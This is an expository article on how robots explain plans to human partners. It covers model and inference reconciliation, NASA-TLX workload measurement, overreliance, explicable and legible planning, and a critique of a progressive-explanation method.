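# Explanations in human-robot teams when the robot out-computes its human partner

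## Human-robot teams, explanations and the measurement of mental effort

A human-robot team consists of at least one person and one robot whose tasks depend on each other and serve a shared goal. An explanation in such a team is a message that gives the person the robot's reasons for an action or plan. Researchers in robotics, automated planning and human factors study what these messages should contain and how much mental effort they require from the person. The person may know every fact of the task and still be unable to follow the robot's reasoning.

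A planetary rover and its human supervisor make a simple team. The supervisor picks targets, watches the rover's progress and can stop it. The rover drives, takes pictures and sends them back. If she asks for a picture of a rock and the rover first turns its camera towards a calibration target, she may conclude that it has misread the order and halt a sound plan. A one-line message about the calibration would prevent that.

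Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that people want an explanation when someone's action surprises them, even if it was the best one available. In the rover team, the explanation gives both partners the same understanding of the situation, which human-factors researchers call shared situation awareness. It also helps them coordinate, because the supervisor now knows that the picture will arrive a little later and can plan her work around the delay.

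Sreedharan and colleagues describe trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and they observe that people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust. But a supervisor's trust is justified only where the rover is reliable, so a good explanation should also help her catch its mistakes. The book therefore requires explanations to be sound, which means that the stated reason must be the real one and that the decision should change if the reason turns out to be false. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for soundness, because a misleading explanation can please people who hear what they wanted to hear. The book also requires explanations to be comprehensible, so that people can follow them without an unreasonable amount of inference. How much is unreasonable depends partly on the person's role. An engineer who is debugging the rover will accept a lot of technical detail, but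 a supervisor in the middle of a mission has less attention to spare.

### Planning models

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its planning model contains the starting situation, the goal, a set of facts that can be true or false, and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can perform it), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the robot reaches that action and the goal holds at the end. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost.

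The rover's model for the picture needs only three actions, each with a cost of 1:

- Calibrate the camera. This has no precondition, and its effect is a valid calibration.
- Take the picture. The precondition is a valid calibration. Afterwards the rover has the picture, and the calibration lapses.
- Send the picture. The rover must have the picture, and afterwards the supervisor has it too.

At the start, the camera has no valid calibration. The goal is for the supervisor to have the picture. The optimal plan is therefore to calibrate, take the picture and send it, at a cost of 3. Real planning problems have the same components but many more facts and actions. Calibration is a standard part of such problems. For example, a plan in *Explainable Planning* (2017) for a rover problem from a planning competition includes a calibration step lasting five units of time.

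### Model reconciliation

The supervisor also has a model of the rover's task. Suppose it matches the rover's model, except that she does not know that taking a picture requires a valid calibration or that the calibration lapses afterwards. She expects the rover to take the picture and send it, at a cost of 2. The rover's plan would also work in her model, but it costs 3 there, and the calibration seems unnecessary.

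Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gave this situation a formal definition. They write M^R for the robot model and M^H for the human model, meaning the person's picture of the robot's task and not of her own abilities. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and it is infinite if the plan fails there. C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan π\* calls for an explanation when

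C(π\*, M^R) = C\*(M^R), but C(π\*, M^H) > C\*(M^H).

In words, the plan is optimal for the robot but looks suboptimal to the person. For the rover, the left side is 3 = 3 and the right side is 3 > 2. A robot has no direct access to the plan its partner expects, so the method in *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) computes that plan from the human model and compares it with the robot's own.

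To repair the mismatch, Chakraborti and colleagues break each model into elementary statements, such as "this action has this precondition" or "the goal includes this fact". Each change adds one statement to the human model or removes one, and must bring that model closer to the robot model. The robot therefore cannot explain its plan with something that is false in its own model. An explanation is a set of such changes that brings the robot's plan closer to being optimal in the human model. It is complete if the plan becomes optimal there, so that the person can think of no better plan. Sreedharan and colleagues later made completeness part of the definition of an explanation.

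A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that achieves completeness. For the rover, it contains only the statement that taking a picture requires a valid calibration.

| Plan | Cost in the robot model | Cost in the human model, before | Cost in the human model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take picture, send | fails | 2 | fails |
| Calibrate, take picture, send | 3 | 3 | 3 |

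The supervisor still does not know that the calibration lapses. This makes no difference for a single picture, so the explanation leaves it out. If she then asks for two pictures, she will expect one calibration where the rover performs two, and the rover will have to supply the missing fact. The explanation is therefore "complete" only for one plan. The rover could avoid the second message by listing every difference between the models at the outset, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a model patch explanation. This is easy to compute, but it can be very long, and much of it may be irrelevant to the plan. The rover could instead list only the differences that concern actions in the plan, but that list can still include needless facts, and it can miss an error about some other action that makes a rival plan look better.

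A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns more about the robot. The paper's example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot's plan contains a single tucking action. A person who knows none of this needs only one fact to accept the plan, that driving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will stop making sense to her, because she doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso and will expect an extra crouching action. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that still justifies the plan whatever other true facts she learns about the robot. Here it contains two facts, that tucking lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. It is never shorter than the minimally complete explanation.

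Mismatches can also run the other way. In a Mars rover problem in *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), an imaginary Martian observer believes that several of the rover's actions have extra preconditions, and so expects a longer plan than the rover needs. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that showing the observer that the shorter plan works is not enough, because other errors in the observer's model may make an even better plan seem possible.

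To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the human model and tries single changes, then combinations, until it reaches a model in which the robot's plan is optimal. Each time it checks whether the plan is optimal, it may have to solve a new planning problem. If the models differ on ten points, it has to consider 2^10, or 1,024, combinations in the worst case. One way to shorten the search is to start with changes that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects.

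The 2017 definitions rest on some strong assumptions. The robot has the human model in the same formal language as its own, although in practice it would have to learn that model. The person can compute an optimal plan as well as the planner can. All changes count equally and come in no particular order. The robot also assumes its own model is correct, though *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) acknowledges that an explanation may reveal an error in it. For example, the supervisor might reply that engineers have replaced the camera with one that needs no calibration.

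### Mental workload

The number of facts in an explanation only roughly indicates how hard it is to understand. Researchers who want to know how much effort it takes the listener turn to mental workload, here defined as the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and memory. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload in the literature. Some define it by the task, some by the person's effort and some by the resulting performance, while the most cited definitions combine all three.

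Theories of attention differ too. An early model treats a person as a single channel that can carry only so much information. Daniel Kahneman's 1973 capacity model replaces the channel with a limited supply of attention that people can divide among tasks. Christopher Wickens later proposed several supplies, so that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. For example, a driver can follow spoken directions more easily than written ones because reading competes with watching the road. On Wickens's theory, a supervisor watching the rover's video feed would do better with a spoken explanation than with text on the same screen.

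Working memory holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. It can hold only a few items at a time, and new items easily push out old ones. To check even the small rover explanation, the supervisor has to keep in mind the plan she expected, the new precondition and the rover's plan, and then see that her own plan fails. If an explanation contains several facts that matter only in combination, she must hold all of them before any makes sense. Meanwhile, her own task also needs working memory.

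### The NASA Task Load Index

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed for aviation in the 1980s. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, they reviewed ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments. The final questionnaire has six scales.

| Scale | What the person rates |
|---|---|
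| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure its pace created |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks she was, from good to poor |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to perform at that level |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed she felt |

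According to NASA's manual, the person rates each scale by marking a line divided into 20 intervals, which yields a score from 0 to 100. She then chooses from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales the one that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she chose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15.

Suppose the supervisor rates mental demand at 80, physical demand at 10, temporal demand at 60, performance at 30, effort at 70 and frustration at 40, with weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1. Her weighted score is 950/15, or about 63. Many researchers now skip the weights and take the plain average, which would give her a score of about 48. This variant is called Raw TLX, and Babaei and colleagues describe it as the recommended approach. Two studies that report "the NASA-TLX score" may therefore have calculated it differently.

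The NASA-TLX questionnaire spread beyond aviation long ago. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly a tenth of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

If two groups do the same task with different explanations, NASA-TLX ratings give a quick comparison of how demanding each group found it, and the six scales hint at why. Their meaning beyond that is less certain. NASA tells participants that there are no effective "rulers" for workload and that people interpret the scales in individual ways. Ratings probably don't rise linearly with workload, so a score of 80 does not indicate a third more workload than a score of 60. Babaei and colleagues also mention two samples of people who did nothing but wait and still averaged 12.0 and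 14.8, so zero is not a natural floor.

A single workload rating after the task cannot distinguish a short peak from a steady load, yet a badly timed explanation may do its harm in a few seconds. High workload can cause failure, but people who notice that they have failed may also rate the task as harder. The overall score includes physical demand and frustration, so an explanation that makes thinking easier may barely change it, and the mental demand scale alone is often more useful.

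Experts disagree about how far to trust the instrument. Hart, one of its inventors, judged it reliably sensitive to the differences that experimenters care about. Babaei and colleagues tested it alongside a newer questionnaire and found little evidence that the two agreed or that either was sensitive enough for typical questions in human-computer interaction. It therefore seems sensible to put more weight on a difference in ratings when errors or response times point the same way, and to read little into the absence of a difference. Low ratings also don't prove understanding, since a supervisor who ignores the rover's explanation may find the task easy.

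### Overreliance

The human partner may also approve a bad plan. Overreliance means accepting a machine's action or advice when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) extends the term to inappropriately handing a decision over to a machine. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which a person relies on a machine appropriately when she can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

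Overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. The two often occur together, but a supervisor who distrusts the rover may still approve its plan because she has no time to check it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that overreliance is typically unintentional. If the rover in a study is always right, every approval is correct, and researchers cannot tell from a high rate of agreement whether supervisors understood the explanation or just went along with it. To detect overreliance, researchers must include some trials in which the rover is wrong and count how often supervisors approve its plan anyway.

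## Why a robot's greater computing power creates a need for easier explanations

People send robots into situations that require more computing power than a person has. Yu Zhang and Mehrdad Zakershahrak start from this observation in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*. A robot explaining its plan to a copy of itself would only need to describe its reasoning correctly, because the copy could repeat every step. A human partner may not be able to. Zhang and Zakershahrak therefore distinguish between the right explanation, which is correct from the explainer's side, and a good explanation, which the listener can use. They conclude that a robot should choose its explanations partly by how much mental effort they demand. Their method does this by putting the facts in an order that is easier to follow.

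*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) quotes Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, who argued in 2010 that the power of an explanation depends on the what-if questions it allows a person to answer. For example, a supervisor who has understood a rover's route should be able to predict roughly what the rover would do if one of the roads closed. The inferences people can draw limit what can be explained to them.

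Zhang and Zakershahrak don't measure how often robots out-compute their partners, but examples are easy to find. Their argument also makes a more doubtful assumption, that an explanation must pass the robot's computation on to the listener. Finding a plan can take an enormous search, yet a person can confirm that the plan is valid just by checking its actions one by one. Confirming that it is optimal is harder, because she has to know something about every other plan. The argument is therefore much stronger for the question "Why is this the best plan?" than for "Will this plan work?"

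### Missing facts and missing inferences

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why a person who can see the robot's plan may still ask for an explanation. Her knowledge of the task may be incomplete or wrong (knowledge mismatch), or she may have the facts but be unable to work out what follows from them in the time available (inferential limitation).

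The running example is a case of knowledge mismatch. A robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on a map. Both started with the same map, but the robot has since found that one passage is blocked and that another, which the commander believes is on fire, is clear. The commander expects the robot to take a route through the blocked passage. Once two short messages correct her map, the robot's route is the best one on it.

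One way to tell the two cases apart is to run the robot's planner on the human model. If the robot's plan is not optimal in that model, the person lacks a fact or believes a false one. If the plan is optimal in that model and she still cannot see why, she needs help with the reasoning rather than more facts about the task. A person can have both problems.

Zhang and Zakershahrak's paper blurs this distinction. It mentions both "information asymmetry" and different cognitive capabilities, then groups them under the heading of model differences. But its mathematical models contain only facts, goals, actions and costs, so they don't represent how many plans a person can compare in a minute.

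### A survey of ten sites

Suppose a rover must leave its base, visit ten sites in any order and return by the shortest route. Its supervisor has the same map and can look up any of the 55 distances between pairs of the 11 places on it.

The rover has ten choices for the first site, nine for the second and so on, which gives 10 × 9 × ... × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. This counts each round trip twice, once in each direction, so there are 1,814,400 distinct routes. Calculating all their lengths takes about 18 million additions, which an ordinary laptop can do in a few seconds at most. A supervisor who checked one route per second without a break would need exactly 21 days.

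She can easily check the length of the rover's route by adding 11 distances, and she can try a few alternatives and find that they are longer. This doesn't show her that the rover's route is the shortest, because she has left nearly all the others unchecked.

Model reconciliation, in which the robot explains a plan by changing the human model until the plan is optimal there too, cannot help her. The two models are identical, so the rover's route π\* has the same cost in both, and that cost is the lowest possible in both:

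C(π\*, M^R) = C\*(M^R) and C(π\*, M^H) = C\*(M^H).

This case does not meet the condition for an explanation. The minimally complete explanation contains no changes, and even a full list of the differences between the models would be empty. By the formal standard, the supervisor already understands the route.

The example can also include a small knowledge mismatch, where the road between sites 3 and 8 has closed and only the rover has this information. Each round trip uses 11 of the 55 connections, so any one connection appears in a fifth of the round trips. The message "the road between 3 and 8 is closed" therefore eliminates 362,880 routes and leaves 1,451,520. It may well be a minimally complete explanation, since it is one fact long and makes the rover's new route optimal in the supervisor's model. But she still has no practical way to see that the new route is the best of those that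 remain, because that would require far more reasoning than she can do.

### Inference reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, use the term inference reconciliation for explanations that make up for a difference in reasoning power. The planner's algorithm, 𝔸, takes a planning problem Π and a property τ that the plan should have, such as being optimal, and produces a plan π. The person's own reasoning, 𝔸^H, does not reach π from the same problem. An explanation ℰ is extra information that lets the person reach π. Unlike model reconciliation, inference reconciliation leaves Π unchanged.

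The survey describes two broad ways to provide such help, which a system can combine. In the first, the person asks questions about the plan, such as why it contains a certain action. The system can answer with a chain of causes, in which each action makes a fact true that a later action needs, until the plan reaches its goal. For example, the rover calibrates its camera because the picture requires it, and it takes the picture because the supervisor wants one.

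She may also ask why the robot did not choose a different plan. Researchers call the plan she has in mind a foil. Some systems treat a foil as a constraint, find a plan that satisfies it and compare the result with the original. In the ten-site survey, the supervisor might ask why the rover does not go directly between sites 3 and 4, which are close together. The rover plans again with that connection included and replies that the best such route is 4 kilometers longer. This one answer covers 362,880 routes and addresses the alternative she asked about. It saves her effort, but she cannot check that the rover found the best route of that kind, so she has to trust another calculation.

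The second way is abstraction, which means grouping or omitting details so that there are fewer items to compare. If the ten sites form three tight groups that lie far apart, the supervisor can think of each group as a single stop. A base and three stops allow only three round trips, which she can compare herself. This works as long as the distances within each group are too small to change the answer. If the groups are loose, the shortest route may leave a group and return to it later, and treating each group as one stop will mislead her.

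A third possibility is for the robot to give its partner a complete proof. Planning researchers have developed certificates showing that a problem has no solution, and "no route is shorter than this one" is a claim of that kind. But Chakraborti and colleagues note that these certificates can be quite complicated and are not meant for end users. They help engineers debug a system. A certificate would be the right explanation in Zhang and Zakershahrak's sense, but it would be of no use to a supervisor during a mission.

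Some of the methods in the survey are older than model reconciliation. In *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) describe earlier methods for explaining complex decisions as isolated efforts, most of them limited in scope. They propose a general framework in which the system simplifies its own model in a series of steps and explains its decision using the simpler version. They argue that many existing methods are special cases of this framework.

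### The perfect planner in the human model

In their 2017 paper on model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly assumed that the person plans as well as the planner does. They wrote that an optimal plan "requires no further explanation" for someone with the same planning model and reasoning abilities.

Zhang and Zakershahrak kept this assumption even though their paper begins by rejecting it. They model an explanation as a series of single changes to the human model. They assume that after each change the person has the optimal plan for her updated model, and they measure her effort at that step as the distance between the old model and plan and the new ones. One version of the measure uses the difference in cost between the two optimal plans, and another counts the edits that turn one plan into the other. Both count only the effort of changing her mind, so planning itself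 adds nothing. In the ten-site survey with identical maps, the explanation would contain no steps, and her effort would be zero.

Their tests have the same limitation. They created a listener by randomly deleting some preconditions and effects from the robot's model of a rover problem. The simulated listener therefore lacked some facts but had unlimited computing power. They left experiments with people to future work. An easier order may well help people, but these simulations are not evidence about a gap in computing power.

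Assuming that the human partner is a perfect planner has advantages. A researcher can calculate what a perfect planner would expect, but nobody can describe a tired supervisor's expectations as precisely. The assumption is also harmless in small problems. For example, anyone who learns that taking a picture requires a valid calibration can see at once why a rover calibrates its camera.

In larger problems, the assumption can make an explanation too short, because it leaves the person with an inference she cannot make, or too long, because the robot corrects a mistaken belief that would matter only to someone who had thought of a clever rival plan. If the supervisor has considered just four alternative routes, the robot only needs to show why those four are worse. Methods that respond to a stated foil take advantage of this, but they require her to name the alternative and don't help much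 if she has only a vague feeling that the route looks odd.

### Should the person simply defer?

If the robot plans better than its human partner, she could let it do the job. Explanations take up her attention, and her corrections may make the plan worse.

A large body of experiments gives this objection some support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever partner did better alone, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. They did better than people alone, with g = 0.64.

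People and AI systems working together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when the system was stronger (g = −0.54). A robot that out-computes its human partner seems to fall into the second case.

One study in the analysis shows the pattern within a single design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the system's help 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the system again scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people with its help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system, while people who are worse than the system overrule it at the wrong moments.

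In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, whether the AI system gave an explanation made no significant difference to how well the person and the system performed together, and they suggest that researchers might shift their attention to other factors. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, likewise write that explanations do not consistently help people and AI systems do better together. These findings are evidence against the idea that merely providing an explanation improves decisions. They are weaker evidence about explanations designed to save effort, because the meta-analysis compared experiments by whether an explanation was given, not by how hard it was to follow. The results also varied widely between experiments, and there were too few studies to test whether explanations help only with certain kinds of AI system.

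It is also unclear how far the meta-analysis applies to human-robot teams. About 85% of its results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. That is more like a supervisor approving or rejecting a rover's route than two partners each doing part of a job. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that the person and the AI system could each do alone, whereas many human-robot teams exist because neither partner can do the job alone. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average result was positive but not statistically significant (g = 0.22).

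The first of three main replies to the case for deference is that the person may have goals or facts that the robot lacks. The rover minimizes distance, but the supervisor may have just heard that a storm will reach site 6 by noon. In that case the rover has solved the wrong problem, even if its route is the shortest. To notice this, she needs to know what the rover minimized and what it assumed about the sites, but she doesn't need to compare 1.8 million routes. For this purpose, a short statement of the rover's goal and assumptions is more useful than an argument that its route is optimal.

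Another reply is that she can't defer completely, because she has to coordinate her own actions with the robot's. If she must bring a fresh battery to the fourth stop, she needs to know which site that is, when the rover will get there and what would make it change the order. But she mostly needs the plan itself and some warning of changes, so this is a better argument for good communication than for explaining why the plan is best.

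Finally, the human partner may have to answer for the result. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation. In those cases, it still matters whether the person does better with the machine than without it, even if the machine would score higher alone. Mirsky and colleagues add that a person may authorize a system to gather information and still expect to keep control over consequential decisions.

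Keeping a person in charge achieves little if she cannot judge what she is approving. Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that passing a decision to someone who lacks the context, time or expertise is ineffective. If a supervisor has ten seconds to approve a robot's route and cannot understand the explanation in that time, she will in practice defer to the robot but still be responsible for the decision.

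Deferring to the robot therefore seems reasonable for the pure calculation in a task, provided that the robot has a good record on similar problems. Deferring is much less reasonable for the choice of goals and the facts used in the calculation. If the robot can get only limited attention from its partner, it should probably direct that attention to the goals and facts first.

### Plans that need less explanation

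A robot can also avoid some explanations by choosing an explicable plan instead, meaning one that matches what the person expects. In the search-and-rescue example, the robot could take a passage that both maps show as full of movable rubble and clear its way through. The commander would see that this works, although it is not the best route on either map.

Sreedharan and colleagues built a planner that weighs the cost of such detours against the cost of talking. In their 2019 demonstration, an ordinary move costs the robot 10, going through a door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50. The robot's best route takes eight ordinary moves, for a total of 80, and requires two messages to the commander. The robot takes this route when each message costs 1. When each message costs 100, the total would be 280, so the planner switches to a route through a door that the commander believes is locked.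 This route takes more effort but needs only one message, because the commander sees the door open and learns that it was unlocked. Plans that trade off the two costs are called balanced plans. The cost of a message can include the listener's effort in processing it, so the method can account for mental workload if someone supplies a number for it.

Explicable planning usually models the human as a perfect planner, like the robot. In the ten-site survey, where the rover and its supervisor have identical maps, such a model would expect the rover's own plan, so the rover would have nothing to adjust. A real supervisor might instead expect the rover to drive to the nearest unvisited site each time. Suppose that rule gives a route of 46 kilometers when the shortest is 40. The rover could follow the rule so that she understands every move, but it would drive 6 extra kilometers on every survey.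 Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a misunderstanding would do.

Legible plans make it easy to tell which of several possible goals the robot is pursuing. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe a robot that heads for one room in a building while a commander watches from outside. The robot drives over some obstacles to stay away from the other rooms, so that the commander does not think it is going to one of them.

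The method uses a planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal. At each step of each plan, it estimates how likely an observer would be to assign the robot each possible goal. For each goal, it divides the lowest cost of any plan by the lowest cost of a plan that includes the actions seen so far. If the lowest cost of reaching a room is 8, and the lowest cost with the robot's actions included is 10, the ratio is 0.8. Goals with higher ratios count as more probable. A plan scores well if the true goal stands out from the others early and remains more probable than they are. The method also subtracts a length penalty, which the designer can adjust.

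Persiani and Hellström tested this on ten problems in each of nine standard planning domains. The averages below compare the chosen plan with the optimal one when the planner supplied 200 candidates.

| Penalty for length | Legibility, relative to the optimal plan | Cost, relative to the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the plans were on average about 50% more legible than the optimal plans and more than twice as long. With a strong penalty, they were hardly different from the optimal plans. The results varied widely between domains. When the simulated observer saw every action and there was no penalty, legibility on a campus problem rose by 32% and plan cost by 10%. In a block-stacking problem, legibility rose by 144%, but the plans were more than six times as long, partly because the robot could repeat some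 actions in loops that made its goal more obvious. A designer therefore cannot assume that making plans more legible will raise plan cost by a standard amount.

The observer in these tests was a program that used the same planner as the robot, so the two had equal computing power. The researchers varied how much the observer saw by hiding up to 80% of the actions and their details, which again changed its information rather than its reasoning ability. Some evidence from people supports a simpler kind of legibility. Persiani and Hellström cite a 2015 experiment by Anca Dragan and colleagues in which participants had to act on their guess about a robot arm's goal, and legible movements made the collaboration more fluent. Researchers have not tested whether people would also find the longer plans from the nine domains easier to read.

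## Putting the parts of an explanation in order: the escape-room experiment

A robot that keeps its best plan has to explain it one fact at a time. Its human partner updates her understanding of the task as each fact arrives, and a fact given at the wrong point can make her abandon a plan she had just accepted. In *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, Zhang and Zakershahrak therefore make the order of the facts part of the explanation.

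Still assuming that the person replans optimally after every fact, they measure the effort of fact i as the distance ρᵢ between the model and plan she had before it and those she has after it. The effort of the whole explanation is the sum

ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ... + ρₙ.

A progressive explanation is a complete explanation whose facts, in the order the robot gives them, make this sum as small as possible.

### Amy and Monica

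Zhang and Zakershahrak illustrate the idea with two friends, Amy and Monica. Amy suggests a trip to an outlet mall. Monica knows that her car is ready, that the rain will stop soon, and that the shops are closed because today is a holiday. She mentions the car and the weather first, which makes Amy keener on the trip. Then she mentions the holiday and suggests the park instead, which annoys Amy.

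In the formal version, each outing has a cost. Going to the outlet costs Amy 5 and going to the park costs her 10. When the car is ready and the sun is out, the outlet costs 1 and the park costs 9. The example doesn't specify the costs when only one of these conditions holds, so we assume the lower costs require both.

| Order of the facts | Cost of Amy's best plan, at the start and after each fact | Total change | Total squared change |
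|---|---|---|---|
| Car, weather, holiday | 5, 5, 1, 9 | 12 | 80 |
| Holiday, car, weather | 5, 10, 10, 9 | 6 | 26 |
| Car, holiday, weather | 5, 5, 10, 9 | 6 | 26 |

In Monica's order, the weather lowers the cost of Amy's plan by 4, and the holiday then raises it by 8. If Monica starts with the holiday, Amy switches to the park at once, and the other two facts together lower the cost slightly. Amy hears the same three facts either way, but the total change in cost is half as large when the holiday comes first.

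The table also shows a limit of the measure. Of the six possible orders of the three facts, the two that end with the holiday score 12 and the other four score 6. Monica could therefore mention her car first and the holiday second without penalty, because the car alone does not change the cost of Amy's plan. Amy would probably still prefer to hear about the holiday first.

Once Amy knows about the holiday, the park is the only plan left, so by the 2017 definition of a complete explanation Monica could stop there. Zhang and Zakershahrak also require the plan to have the same cost in both models. Amy would still think the park costs 10 when it costs 9, so Monica has to mention both the car and the weather to correct her.

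### Four measures of effort

The total depends on how distance is measured, and Zhang and Zakershahrak propose four measures. In these, πᵢ is the person's best plan after fact i (π₀ is the plan she first expects), cᵢ is the cost of πᵢ, and d is the edit distance between two plans, the smallest number of changes to individual actions that turns one into the other.

| Measure | Effort of one step |
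|---|---|
| Cost difference | \|cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁\| |
| Squared cost difference | (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)² |
| Edit distance | d(πᵢ₋₁, πᵢ) |
| Squared edit distance | d(πᵢ₋₁, πᵢ)² |

The plain cost difference penalizes reversals. If the cost of the person's plan has to rise from 5 to 9, any series of steps that only goes up totals 4, whether it takes one jump or four small steps. Squaring the differences also penalizes large jumps, since one jump of 4 scores 16 and four steps of 1 score 4 in total.

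Edit distance suits cases where two plans cost about the same but look very different. In one of the paper's maps, an obstacle blocks the route the person expects, and she wrongly believes that two other passages are blocked. Learning that one of them is clear would let her keep most of her old route with a small detour, so a robot using edit distance would tell her about that passage. But edit distance doesn't help Monica, because Amy's plan has a single action and replacing the outlet with the park takes one edit whenever it happens, so all six orders tie.

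These measures are guesses about what makes an explanation tiring, and they leave out some likely sources of effort. For example, a fact that doesn't change the plan counts as zero effort under all four measures, but the person still has to remember it in case it matters later.

### The search and its proof

If the two models differ in ten facts, a robot could present all ten in 3,628,800 orders. It doesn't need to examine every order, because the effort of a step depends only on the person's model before and after it. The robot can instead search among the 1,024 models the person might have along the way.

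Zhang and Zakershahrak use A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of partial explanations and always extends the one with the lowest sum of g, the effort so far, and h, an estimate of the effort still to come. If h is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining effort, the first complete explanation that A\* selects has the lowest total effort.

For the cost difference, h is the gap between the cost of the person's current plan and the cost c\* of the robot's plan. If Amy's plan costs 5 and the robot's costs 9, the remaining changes must add up to at least 4, so the estimate is admissible. The same reasoning works for edit distance, because changing one plan into another through intermediate plans never takes fewer edits than changing it directly.

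The proof for the two squared measures is wrong. The estimate for squared cost is

h = ½(cᵢ − c\*)²,

and the proof rests on the claim that a₁² + ... + aₙ² ≤ ½(a₁ + ... + aₙ)². An admissible estimate needs the opposite, that the sum of the squares is at least as large as the expression on the right. That doesn't hold in general either. Four steps of size 1 have a squared effort of 4, but the formula predicts ½ × 4² = 8. The estimate can therefore be too high, and A\* loses its guarantee.

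The error can make A\* choose the wrong explanation. Suppose the cost must rise by 6. The robot can explain the plan in six steps of size 1, with a squared effort of 6, or in three steps of size 2, with a squared effort of 12. After one step, the six-step explanation has g + h = 1 + 12.5 = 13.5. The sum for the three-step explanation is 12 after its first step, 10 after its second and 12 at the end. A\* therefore completes the three-step explanation and stops, although the six-step explanation requires half the squared effort.

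Replacing the factor of ½ with 1/n, where n is the maximum number of facts remaining, fixes the estimate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (cᵢ − c\*)²/n never overestimates the remaining effort, whereas the factor of ½ is safe only when the robot has at most two facts left to give. A lower estimate gives A\* less guidance, so the corrected search would probably take longer.

### Results on the rover problems

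Zhang and Zakershahrak tested the squared cost measure on two rover problems with their simulated listeners. The robot's model had 75 preconditions and effects, each with a 10% chance of being missing from the human model. They compared progressive explanations with concise ones, which contain as few facts as possible, without regard to order. The table gives averages over ten runs for each problem.

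| | Progressive | Concise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared change, first problem | 83.0 | 97.0 |
| Squared change, second problem | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Number of facts, first problem | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Number of facts, second problem | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Search time, first problem | 160 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Search time, second problem | 183 seconds | 32 seconds |

On the first problem, the progressive explanations reduced the average squared change by about 14%, but the search took almost five times as long. The reduction came from four of the ten runs, and three quarters of it came from a single run, in which the score fell from 169 to 63. In three other runs, the explanation had one fact or none, so there was nothing to put in order. On the second problem, the reduction was about 1%.

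Some of the scores also reflect an odd convention. When the human model contained no workable plan, the researchers set the plan's cost to 0, so a person who sees no way to do the job is treated the same as one whose plan has zero cost. Several runs scored exactly 169, or 13², which fits a single jump from no plan to a plan with a cost of 13.

The explanations were so short that the faulty estimate probably made little difference. Speed is a more serious problem. In a further test with 11 missing preconditions and effects, the search took 1,342 seconds (more than 22 minutes) to produce an explanation with three facts, which is longer than a supervisor would wait.

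### Learning the order from people

The next study replaced the fixed formulas with data. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) asked people to explain something, then looked for a measure of effort that would account for the order in which people gave the parts of their explanation.

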